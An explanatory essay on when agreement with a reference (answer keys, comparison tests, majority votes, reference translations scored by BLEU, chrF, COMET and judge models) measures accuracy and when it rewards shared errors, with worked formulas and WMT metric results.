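# Scoring answers by agreement with a reference: when it measures accuracy and when it rewards conformity

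## What it means to score an answer against a reference

Many tests score an answer by comparing it with a reference, which is something the tester already trusts, such as a stored answer key, a human translation, another language model's verdict, or the answer most other people gave. The agreement score is either the share of answers that match the reference or a graded measure of how closely they match. It can differ from accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, whenever the reference is wrong or too narrow, though readers tend to treat the two as the same.

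*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects very hard questions from experts to test AI models. One physics question concerns four distant stars. A first observer sees the same angle between every pair of them. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees from both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θᵢⱼ is the angle between stars i and j. The answer key gives −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative, so a ratio of two such terms can't be either.

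The correct value follows from relativity, which makes the ratio of (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) to (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) the same for every observer. For the first observer all the angles are equal, so the ratio is 1 for both observers. The requested quantity is therefore (1 − cos θ₁₂)/(1 − cos θ₂₃) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer, and the grader marked it wrong. The case comes from an audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The audit's reviewer found that the answer key's author had the correct algebra but made an arithmetic mistake in the last step.

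The model lost a mark for correct dissent, meaning that its answer was right but differed from a faulty reference. A model that had made the same mistake as the key's author would have gained the mark through a shared error. Questions much simpler than one about relativity can also have faulty references. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) reports a school-level problem that begins "You had 14 bags", asks how many bags there are, and has 2 as its stored answer.

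### Accuracy, agreement and the majority

Makers of medical tests have the same difficulty, and a regulator has set it out with unusual clarity. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), a document of the US Food and Drug Administration, contains a worked example with 220 subjects, 51 of whom have the condition in question. Every subject takes a new test and an imperfect comparison test, and a definitive method then establishes who really has the condition. Sorted by which test was right, the subjects fall out like this:

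| | Comparison test right | Comparison test wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New test right | 204 | 8 |
| New test wrong | 1 | 7 |

The new test is right for 212 subjects (96.4%) and the comparison test for 205 (93.2%). They agree on 211 (95.9%). Someone without the definitive method could measure only this agreement, and would count the nine disagreements as errors by the new test. The new test is actually right in eight of those nine cases. It makes eight errors in total, but seven would go uncounted because the comparison test makes the same mistakes.

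Suppose another firm sells an exact copy of the comparison test. The copy agrees with the comparison test on all 220 subjects and is right for 205. It ranks first by agreement, but the new test ranks above it by accuracy because it is right for seven more subjects.

From cases like this, the FDA concludes that poor agreement may mean the new test is worse than the comparison or better, and that no statistical analysis of the agreement data can determine which. The agency therefore lets a maker report "sensitivity", the share of people with the condition whom the test catches, only if the test was compared with the best available method of establishing the truth. If it was compared with anything weaker, the same calculation is called "positive percent agreement". In the example, the new test's positive percent agreement is 90.9% and its sensitivity is 86.3%, so the agreement figure overstates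 how well the test detects the condition.

Agreement with the majority is a third quantity, which people confuse with the other two. The reference is whatever most respondents said, and the respondent being tested is often one of them. Sometimes the majority is an excellent guide to the truth. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well four AI models could report which way the symbols on eye charts pointed, each in a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode. Across the eight combinations of model and mode, agreement with the majority tracked accuracy almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998). The best-scoring combination agreed with the majority 97.2% of the time and was right 97.0% of the time; for a weak one the figures were 44.2% and 43.0%. Part of this correlation is built in, because each combination's own answers counted towards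 the majority. A larger problem is that every symbol on one chart pointed right, and the models share a tendency to answer "right". The majority matched the truth on that chart because of this shared bias, which a chart of symbols all pointing left would presumably have exposed.

*NepPlural* (2026) used several models to label the attitudes behind online comments about migration from Nepal, then compared the majority label with the label native speakers had agreed on. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models' majority scored 0.39 in one set-up and 0.50 in another when they had to assign an attitude to every comment. It scored 0.74 when they could answer that a comment expressed no attitude. The forced choice had led the models to make the same mistake, agreeing on attitudes for comments that expressed none.

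### What plays the part of the reference

The oldest automatic scores for language compare a model's text with a reference, which is a text written by a person. The best known is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a human one. A person writes the reference once, and a computer can then score any number of systems against it in seconds, whereas human graders would have to read every output. But a good answer can take many forms, and the reference has only one of them. This is a problem even in mathematics. Ansari and colleagues report a question about the tension in a rope where the key had (√6/18)P and the model gave the equal expression P/(3√6). The test's automatic grader, which scores a formula by its edit distance from the stored one, gave the model zero.

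A judge model, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers, can get around this problem of form. Given an answer key, it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The key is still the reference, and the judge merely applies it. People use such judges because they can handle free wording and cost a small fraction of what human graders do, and on this narrow task they can do very well. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a majority of eleven judges matched the settled human verdict on 96.0% of 400 conversations, and the best single judge on 92.5%. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), Claude Opus with the key reproduced the correct verdict on 99.4% of 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials. The 99.4% figure measures how faithfully the judge applied a key computed from data. It doesn't show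 that other keys are right, and a perfectly faithful judge would still have failed the right answer about the four stars.

Without an answer key, the judge's own opinion becomes the reference. Testers accept this when a task has no stored answer, as with an essay or a piece of advice, or when writing a key would take an expert hours per question. The judge's task is then much harder, because it must work out what is correct instead of just comparing answers. When *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* withheld the key, grading got much worse, and the two smaller open models in the study could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

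The last family of methods has no privileged source and scores each respondent's answer against the other respondents' answers. The simplest version takes a majority vote. A more elaborate version, peer prediction, pays each respondent for what their answer reveals about other people's. These methods suit questions whose answers are impossible to check or too expensive to check often. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) proposes using a vote of eleven language models to label large collections of text that no human has labelled. On one of its trial datasets the vote came fourth, ahead of seven of the individual models, which is a respectable result if you can't know beforehand which model is best.

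Here, "reference model" means a trusted model whose answers or verdicts serve as the reference, such as a judge working without an answer key. Researchers who train language models also use the phrase for the starting version of a model. Some training methods discourage the new version from straying too far from the starting one, which doesn't require assuming that the starting version's answers are right.

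### Ideas needed for the analysis

**Conditional independence of errors.** Two good answerers will often agree simply because both follow the truth, so it matters whether their answers are still related among cases with the same true answer. Their errors are conditionally independent if, among such cases, knowing that one erred doesn't change the chance that the other did. The chance that both err is then the product of their separate chances. In the FDA example, the new test missed 7 of the 51 subjects with the condition and the comparison test missed 11. If the errors were independent, we would expect both tests to miss about 51 × (7/51) × (11/51) ≈ 1.5 subjects, but both missed 6. Something about those subjects presumably made them hard for both tests, so agreement about them is poor evidence that the tests are right.

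Some methods ask for a probability instead of a plain answer. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened scores ln p, which is 0 when p = 1 and falls without limit as p approaches 0. A forecaster who believes rain is 80% likely and says so expects a score of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Exaggerating to 99% lowers the expected score to about −0.93. In general, if a forecaster believes the probability is q, the expected score q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p) is greatest at p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule "proper" if honest forecasting maximises the expected score, and "strictly proper" if, as with the logarithmic rule, no other forecast does equally well.

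The rule rewards honest forecasts of whatever they are scored against, even if that is an answer key with a slip in it. Someone who had seen the slip in the four-stars item and expected the key to contain it would do best by putting most of their probability on −√2.

**Mutual information** measures how much, on average, knowing one answer helps you predict another. For two respondents whose answers are X and Y, it is the sum over all pairs of answers of P(x, y) × log[P(x, y)/(P(x)P(y))], and it is zero exactly when the answers are independent. It can differ completely from agreement. Two people who say "yes" to everything always agree, but their mutual information is zero because their answers never vary. If one person says "yes" half the time and another always says the opposite, they never agree, but you can work out either answer from the other, so their mutual information is one bit (with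 logarithms to base 2). Mutual information is also the average improvement in a forecaster's logarithmic score for predicting Y after seeing X, provided the forecaster knows how often each pair of answers occurs. Like agreement, though, it doesn't distinguish shared mistakes from shared insights.

**Chance-corrected agreement.** Some agreement comes free. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two people sorting remarks into statements and requests for information. If each labels 95% of remarks as statements, and does so at random, they will still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

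κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ)/(1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected if each person used each label as often as before but labelled independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In another of their examples, two people agree on 70 of 100 remarks. One labels 30% of the remarks as statements and the other labels 40%, so Aₑ = 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54 and κ = 0.16/0.46 ≈ 0.35, which is much less impressive than 70%.

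Kappa corrects for agreement due to chance but not for agreement due to shared error. As Artstein and Poesio put it, two observers may "share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". In the FDA's example, the new test has a kappa of about 0.87 with the comparison test and the hypothetical copy has a kappa of 1, so the less accurate test still ranks first after the correction.

A higher agreement score went almost perfectly with higher accuracy on the eye charts, but the order reversed on the copied medical test. Anyone who builds such a score, or decides whether to trust one, therefore needs to know when a higher score means a more accurate answerer.

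## Working out what an agreement score measures

Take a multiple-choice test with K options per question, one of them correct. A model is right with probability m, and the reference, here an answer key, is right with probability r. Suppose for now that their errors are independent, and that when either is wrong, each of the K − 1 wrong options is equally likely. The model can then match the key in two ways. Both may be right, which has probability mr. Or both may be wrong, which has probability (1 − m)(1 − r), and happen on the same wrong option, which has a chance of 1 in K − 1. The expected agreement score is the sum:

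A = mr + (1 − m)(1 − r)/(K − 1)

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) uses essentially this expression as a baseline for how often two models of known accuracy would agree if their mistakes were independent.

If a model is 80% accurate, the key is 90% accurate and each question has four options, the agreement score is A = 0.72 + 0.02/3 ≈ 0.727. The model loses eight points on questions that it gets right and the key gets wrong, and regains less than one point on questions where both happen to give the same wrong answer.

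Collecting the terms in m shows what happens to a ranking:

A = m(Kr − 1)/(K − 1) + (1 − r)/(K − 1)

This is a straight line in m, and it slopes upwards whenever r is greater than 1/K, meaning the key does better than random guessing. So a more accurate model has a higher expected score even if the key is quite bad. But errors in the key shrink the gaps between models. With four options, a ten-point difference in accuracy becomes an 8.7-point difference in agreement if the key is 90% right, and a 4.7-point difference if it is 60% right. At r = 1/K all models have the same expected score, and below that more accurate models have lower expected scores.

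*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) derives the same line and tests it on images of handwritten digits. Toner and Storkey changed 36% of the labels to random wrong digits and trained a neural network on the corrupted data. After each pass through the data, they compared the network's score on corrupted labels with its true accuracy. The two measures fell almost exactly on the predicted line, which has a slope of 0.6. At that slope, the gap between two models' scores is only 60% of the gap between their true accuracies. Because the number of questions needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, a test with these corrupted labels needs roughly 2.8 times as many questions as one with correct labels.

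Toner and Storkey also prove that the top scorer is guaranteed to be the most accurate, whatever models are compared, only if the reference's errors are random, equally common on every question and evenly spread over the wrong options. When they corrupted 42% of the labels between particular pairs of classes and scored a series of decision trees (simple classifiers that apply a sequence of tests), the top scorer had an accuracy 18% below that of the best tree. Losing the guarantee doesn't always matter in practice, though. They also used corrupted labels to decide when to stop training a neural network, across ten corrupted datasets and six training methods, and in 93% of settings this worked about as well as using clean labels.

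### When the model and the key make the same mistakes

Independence is a strong assumption, because a badly worded question or a common misconception can mislead both the person who wrote the key and the model. Models do share mistakes with each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance.

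To allow for this, split the questions according to whether the key is right. Let a be the model's accuracy where the key is right, and let s be the rate at which it repeats the key's answer where the key is wrong. Then

A = ra + (1 − r)s

This holds however the errors are related. In the special case where errors are independent and evenly spread, a = m and s = (1 − m)/(K − 1).

True accuracy has a similar form. If c is the rate at which the model gives the correct answer where the key is wrong, accuracy is ra + (1 − r)c. Subtracting one from the other gives

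agreement − accuracy = (1 − r)(s − c)

So the score overstates a model's accuracy if the model repeats more of the key's errors than it corrects, and understates it if the model corrects more than it repeats. In the FDA's example, the new test corrected eight of the comparison test's errors and repeated seven, so the number of subjects on which the two tests agreed was one lower than the number the new test got right.

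The effect can be much larger. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical case where the reference test detects only half of the people who have typhoid and never gives a false positive. If a new test detects 80% of cases and its misses are independent of the reference test's, it also appears to detect 80% when scored against the reference. If the two tests' results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96%.

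### How a less accurate model comes out ahead

Now compare two models, X and Y, where Y is the less accurate. Y gets the higher agreement score if ra_Y + (1 − r)s_Y is greater than ra_X + (1 − r)s_X, which rearranges to

(1 − r)(s_Y − s_X) > r(a_X − a_Y)

The left side is the marks Y gains by repeating more of the key's mistakes, and the right side is the marks it loses by being less accurate where the key is right. If the key is 90% right, Y must repeat its mistakes nine percentage points more often to offset each point by which Y trails on the questions where the key is right. This can happen because good models differ by only a few points on those questions, while their rates of repeating the key's mistakes can differ by tens of points.

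Suppose a key is right on 900 of 1,000 questions.

| | Where the key is right (900) | Where the key is wrong (100) | Accuracy | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | right on 900 | right on 100 | 100% | 90% |
| Model Y | right on 870 | repeats the key's error on 60, right on 20, wrong in another way on 20 | 89% | 93% |

X makes no mistakes but loses 100 marks on questions where the key is wrong. Y makes 110 mistakes, but 60 of them match the key's errors and earn a mark each, so Y finishes three percentage points ahead. The left side of the inequality is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the right side is 0.9 × (1 − 870/900) = 0.03. Y would have tied with X if it had repeated only 30 of the key's errors.

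Reversals like this happen on real tests. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which a system must choose the dictionary sense of a word in a given sentence. They scored each system's answers to 4,861 questions against successive versions of the key. Against the original key, SANDWiCH, a system built for this task, scored 86.6% and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 85.4%. Against a version an earlier team had corrected by hand, GPT-5.5 led 91.8% to 86.1%. Philippov and colleagues then had three professional lexicographers review 363 suspicious questions, and against the resulting key GPT-5.5 led 95.6% to 85.2%. Between the last two versions, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers went from wrong to right and only five went from right to wrong.

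The size of the final lead should be treated with caution because versions of GPT-5.5 chose which questions went to the lexicographers, so a label could change only if GPT-5.5 disputed it. But GPT-5.5 had no part in the earlier correction, which had already reversed the order. The original order probably arose because specialised systems learned some of the key's mistakes from their training data. When Philippov and colleagues relabelled a standard training collection and retrained three such systems on it, with no other change, the scores rose by several points.

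### Reading a score near or above the key's own accuracy

A perfect answerer has a = 1 and s = 0, so it scores r. This cap can be very low when the reference is poor. In a simulation in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021), a classifier that was 99% accurate agreed with a single unreliable human rater only 74% of the time. Using a panel of five raters as the reference raised its score to 88%, still 11 points below its accuracy.

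The cap also means that a score above r is a sign that the model shares the key's errors. If errors were independent, no model's expected score could exceed r as long as the key beat guessing. Because a can't exceed 1, s must be at least (A − r)/(1 − r). We can therefore tell from Y's score of 93% alone that it repeated at least 30% of the key's mistakes. (The true figure was 60%.) Solving the independent-errors formula for m can also correct a score for a faulty key. With four options, this gives X its correct accuracy of 100%, but it gives Y an impossible 103%, which shows that the independence assumption has failed.

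This argument needs an accurate value for r, but r is usually an estimate. If experts check 200 questions and find the key right on 90%, the sampling error is about plus or minus four points, so a score of 93% would be suspicious but not conclusive. A more direct method is to look at questions where the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this for reward models, which grade answers by how much people would like them. One high-scoring reward model matched 78% of the labels they had flagged as mistaken, against 38% for its peers. They suggest that its developers may have trained it on data that overlapped with the tests or tuned it too closely to them, but they treat the figure as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

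Mistakes in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key to a four-option test is wrong on 5% of questions, and the model's errors are independent of the key's. If the model is 60% accurate, about 7% of the marks it loses are for correct answers marked wrong. If it is 98% accurate, the share is about 71%. A tester could reasonably ignore the key's mistakes when scoring the first model, but not the second.

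The problem is worse when every model in the comparison is more accurate than the reference. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) considers yes/no questions and models that are right wherever the reference is right, and also on some questions where it is wrong. For these models a = 1 and s = 1 − c, so the agreement score is 1 − (m − r). Each extra point of accuracy lowers the score by one point, so the ranking is fully reversed. If the reference is 84% accurate, a model that is 86% accurate scores 98% and one that is 90% accurate scores 94%. Real models don't fit this pattern exactly. When Dorner and colleagues used answers from Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, to rank ten leading models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the order was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

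### When agreement is a fair proxy

For ranking models, agreement is a fair proxy for accuracy under these conditions:

1. The scoring method recognises a right answer in any form. Someone can check this by reading a sample of the answers that lost marks.

2. The key is right much more often than chance. Experts can check this by answering a random sample of the questions afresh. The sample has to be random, because a review of only the disputed questions misses every mistake that the model and the key share. A cheaper check is to see how often two human annotators agree, but it tends to flatter them. If two equally good annotators agree on 80% of four-option questions, the independent-errors formula makes each about 89% accurate; if they share mistakes, the truth is lower. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) accordingly derives upper bounds on annotators' average accuracy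 for cases where nobody knows the true labels.

3. The models score well below r. Once there is an estimate of r, this takes only a glance at the scores.

4. The models repeat the key's mistakes at similar rates. If s is the same for both models, the inequality above says that Y can't outrank X unless it is better where the key is right. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a matching result from simulated medical tests: the measured difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors closely followed the reference's and the other's did not. Agreement scores alone can't establish this condition. It takes a set of questions on which someone has shown the key to be wrong, and these are scarce, since a random sample of 200 questions from a key that is 95% right contains only about ten. Without them, a tester can at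 least ask where the key came from, and be wary if one of the models helped to write it or learned from data with labels from the same source.

5. A model that does better where the key is right does no worse where the key is wrong. This could fail if the key's mistakes cluster in one difficult subject that the otherwise stronger model handles badly. Checking it takes the same scarce questions. On yes/no questions it follows from the fourth condition, because any answer that doesn't repeat a mistake corrects it.

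These conditions concern the ranking of the models. The score is close to a model's actual accuracy only if (1 − r)(s − c) is small, and the simplest way to ensure that is to use a key with very few mistakes.

A tester who can't check the last two conditions can still trust a large enough lead. Since s and c both lie between 0 and 1, a model's score differs from its accuracy by at most 1 − r, so a lead of more than 2(1 − r), or six points for a key that is 97% right, can't be due to the key's mistakes alone. Dorner and colleagues reach the same threshold of 2(1 − r) for a judge model, with r as the share of its marks that are correct. The three best model families on Philippov and colleagues' corrected test are within 0.7 points of each other, and a lead that small would exceed the threshold only if the key were right on more than 99.6% of questions.

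## Comparing a text with a human reference: BLEU and its successors

Even a flawless reference translation can produce misleading scores because it is only one of many good translations, whereas a multiple-choice key misleads only where it is wrong. Machine translation is a good field in which to study this problem because its researchers have spent more than twenty years checking automatic scores against human ratings.

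### How BLEU works

In the early 2000s, human evaluation of a translation system could take weeks, but its developers needed to know the effects of daily changes. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) proposed BLEU, a cheap substitute that measures how close the system's output comes to a professional's translation.

BLEU first calculates what share of the system's n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words, also occur in the reference, for each n from one to four. Each n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as it appears in the reference. This limit, called clipping, lowers the single-word score of "the the the the the the the" against "The cat is on the mat" from 7/7 to 2/7. For a whole test set, the precision pₙ is the number of clipped matches across all sentences divided by the total number of n-grams the system produced.

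Precision falls steeply as n grows, so a plain average would mostly reflect single-word precision. BLEU instead uses the geometric mean, which multiplies the N precisions and takes the Nth root.

Precision also has a loophole. An output consisting only of "of the" has perfect precision against any reference containing that phrase. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the total length of the output, c, and of the reference, r:

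BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N), where BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Suppose the reference is "The drug did not reduce mortality". One system writes "The drug did reduce mortality", which is false. Another writes "Deaths were no lower with the medicine", which is true. Counting n-grams up to three words long gives:

| | "The drug did reduce mortality" | "Deaths were no lower with the medicine" |
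|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 5 of 5 | 1 of 7 |
| Two-word runs matched | 3 of 4 | 0 of 6 |
| Three-word runs matched | 1 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Brevity penalty | e^(1 − 6/5) ≈ 0.82 | 1 |
| BLEU | 0.52 | 0 |

The false sentence loses a little for the missing "not". The true one shares only the word "the" with the reference, and a single zero in the geometric mean makes the whole score zero. (With the usual limit of four words the false sentence would score zero too, since none of its four-word runs match.)

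### Why BLEU needs a whole test set

Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU was unreliable on single sentences. They gave the example of a system that writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". They argued that such mismatches affect all systems and cancel out when the test set is large and the references come from several translators with different styles.

The evidence for BLEU came from 500 Chinese sentences, which three commercial systems and two people had translated into English. With two references, BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of ten native English speakers and 0.96 with those of ten native Chinese speakers. These correlations are impressive, but each rests on only five translators of very different quality, with BLEU scores from 0.05 for the worst machine to 0.26 for the better human. The same human scored 0.35 against four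 references, so a BLEU score is hard to interpret without knowing how many references were used.

The defence only partly answers the example about the drug. In a test of 100 sentences, all with the same word counts as that one, system A could match the reference exactly on 90 and give a true paraphrase on the other ten, while system B also matches exactly on 90 but drops the "not" from the other ten. With the counts pooled as in BLEU, and n-grams still up to three, A scores 0.89 and B scores 0.96. A million sentences in the same proportions would give the same scores, because a larger test averages out chance differences in wording but not consistent differences between systems.

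Adding references can fix the low score of a true paraphrase, but not the high score of a false sentence. If a second translator had written "Deaths were no lower with the drug", the true paraphrase's score would rise from 0 to 0.83. The false sentence would still score 0.52, because adding a reference never removes existing matches.

### When systems write differently from the reference

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) examined a US government evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems. The system that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. In one sentence, it wrote that Iran's foreign minister "will not attend" a conference, while the reference used "would boycott". The system that BLEU ranked second garbled the same sentence and left out the boycott, yet it matched 27 of the reference's individual words, compared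 with 24 for the judges' first choice.

For the underrated entry, English speakers had chosen among machine-made phrases and edited the result. The other six entries plotted were all statistical systems of one type, trained on the same data. Among those six, BLEU explained 87% of the variation in judges' ratings of how much of the meaning the translations conveyed. With the edited entry included, it explained 14%. Callison-Burch and colleagues also found that BLEU greatly underestimated the quality of a system built on hand-written rules when they compared it with statistical systems. They concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing radically different ones.

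BLEU also constrains word order too little. Word sequences that span the boundary between two matching phrases earn no credit, so reordering the phrases doesn't lower the score. For one 18-word output from the same evaluation, Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated that at least 40,320 rearrangements would score about the same, though most would be nonsense.

The reference can have a style that favours some systems. Human translators often keep to the word order and phrasing of the original, producing slightly foreign prose that linguists call "translationese". Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, tested its effect on three English-to-German systems. One had learned only from existing translations, while the other two had also learned from ordinary German text, which made their prose more natural. The researchers then asked linguists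 to reword the reference as much as possible without changing its meaning.

| | Translations only | With automatic post-editing | With back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (out of 100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, ordinary reference (out of 100) | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased reference (out of 100) | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

BLEU ranked the worst system first when it used the ordinary reference. It ranked the systems correctly with the paraphrased reference, although gaps of 0.2 points are too small to rely on by themselves.

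A larger comparison supports the result. Freitag and colleagues scored 22 English-to-German systems from a 2019 competition and used Kendall's tau to measure how well BLEU's ranking matched the human one. Tau is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It rose from 0.72 with the ordinary reference to 0.79 with the paraphrased one. That amounts to about eight more of the 231 pairs in the same order as the human ranking, but among the best seven systems it
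moved Facebook's, which the human raters had ranked first, from sixth place to first.

The matching phrases suggest why. The most common four-token sequence shared by Facebook's output and the ordinary reference was the German for ", he said." (28 times). With the paraphrased reference, the most common matches were sequences such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "7.5 magnitude earthquake". Systems get less credit for stock phrases in the expected place when the reference is paraphrased, so more of the score depends on whether they got the content right.

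Adding references helped much less. Tau rose only to 0.75 with a second ordinary translation, and it was the same with all four references, two ordinary and two paraphrased. BLEU counts a match with any reference, so the ordinary ones still supplied most of the matches, and systems that wrote translationese kept their advantage. Raters judged the paraphrased reference slightly less accurate than the original (81.8 against 85.3), yet BLEU ranked systems better with it. Freitag and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar sentence structures made the paraphrases harder to rate.

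### Looser matching and learned scores

BLEU's successors are designed to give credit to good translations that use different words from the reference. chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, so "reduced" gets partial credit against "reduce". BERTScore uses a language model to convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context, and then pairs up the most similar words in the two texts. It can give "medicine" credit for matching "drug". COMET-22 is a neural network trained on human ratings. It takes the original sentence, the translation and the reference, and predicts the rating a person would give.

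None of these is sure to detect the missing "not". Every word in the false sentence has a clear match in the reference, so a method based on similarity has little basis for giving it a lower score. A trained metric could learn that negation matters, but only if enough of its rated training examples contained such errors.

### The WMT25 comparison

The annual Conference on Machine Translation, or WMT, holds a competition for translation systems and another for the methods that score them. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 scoring methods across 16 language pairs. The organisers chose texts that would be hard to translate, including news, short stories, social media posts and video transcripts, and collected output from about 20 translation systems per pair. For 14 pairs, professional translators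 wrote references from scratch. Human raters marked the errors in each translation, and for most pairs they also gave it a score from 0 to 100.

Lavie and colleagues then asked how well each method agreed with those raters at two levels. The system-level measure looks at every pair of translation systems and compares the method's confidence that one is better with the confidence the human ratings justify. Perfect agreement gives 1 and guessing gives about 0.5. A control method that saw only the original text, and so couldn't tell one translation from another, scored 0.509. The segment-level measure takes individual translations of the same passage and counts how often the method and the human rater put two of them in the same order, or both call them equal. These are some of the results for the 14 pairs with references:

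| Method | Uses the reference? | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, a judge built on OpenAI's o3 | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 as judge | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 (embeddings) | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
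| Mistral 7B as judge | no | 0.527 | 0.274 |

The strong judge models did best at system level, but a small one scored far below BLEU and barely better than guessing. At segment level, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore ranked in the top three. GPT-4.1 even scored slightly below a control that saw only the translation (0.489 against 0.494).

Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the older methods surprising and don't claim to have explained it. They point to harder texts, longer and fewer passages, and a wider range of languages as possible reasons. I don't have a better-founded explanation, but the results for individual translations and for whole systems are compatible. A judge can misorder many individual translations and still rank systems well if its mistakes fall evenly across the systems, because those mistakes cancel in the average.

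These figures also measure agreement with a reference, in this case human raters, who often disagree considerably with one another. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-MT3*, a report on translation models from the Chinese company Tencent, had ten trained annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English out of 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged nearly 16 points. Some of the disagreement between a scoring method and a single rater therefore comes from noise in the rater's scores, especially at segment level, where scores are not averaged over many segments.

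### Poor references and tuned systems

WMT25 also shows that metrics did worse when the reference was weaker than some of the translations being scored. Human raters scored the references alongside the machine output without favouring them. In some language pairs, such as English to Icelandic, the reference ranked clearly above every system. In three others it ranked near the middle: between 9th and 11th of 19 for English to Russian, 11th and 13th of 19 for English to Chinese, and 9th and 12th of 21 for Czech to German. BLEU's system-level score was 0.151 lower on the pairs with poor references than on those with good ones. chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1 fell by similar amounts, while COMET-22, which also uses the source text, fell by only 0.043.

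This is the situation Dorner and colleagues analysed for answer keys. The size of the effect on BLEU is uncertain because the two groups of languages differ in other ways. Several small judge models that never used the reference improved by 0.16 to 0.20 on the pairs with poor references, presumably because they work better in Russian, Chinese and German than in Icelandic or Estonian. But BLEU doesn't depend on proficiency in a language in that way, and the methods that rely most on the reference all did worse on those pairs.

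Using a metric to build a translation system distorts the metric's scores in a different way. Some systems generate many drafts and output the one a metric rates highest, and others train with a metric as the reward. Both methods favor translations that the metric overrates as well as ones that are good. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems likely to have used these methods, COMET-22's system-level score rose from 0.709 to 0.770. BLEU's hardly changed (0.770 to 0.769), probably because few developers now tune to it. So COMET-22 had scored lower than BLEU almost entirely because those systems were included.

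*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its ranking, which is based on automatic metrics, may favour systems that re-rank their drafts, and that the human ranking will replace it. The practical rule for comparing systems is to use a metric that was not used in building any of them.

### Results from 2026

For the next year's competition, WMT (2026) announced that the references would be machine translations corrected by people, or references generated and selected by a program, instead of fresh human translations. This is cheaper, but a corrected translation keeps much of the wording of the system that produced it, so similar systems may match the reference more closely without translating any better.

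*Hy-MT3* reproduces results for the eight language pairs that the organisers had given priority. The best judge models, working without a reference, now led at both levels:

| Method | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word fragments) | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 0.884 | 0.510 |
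| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |

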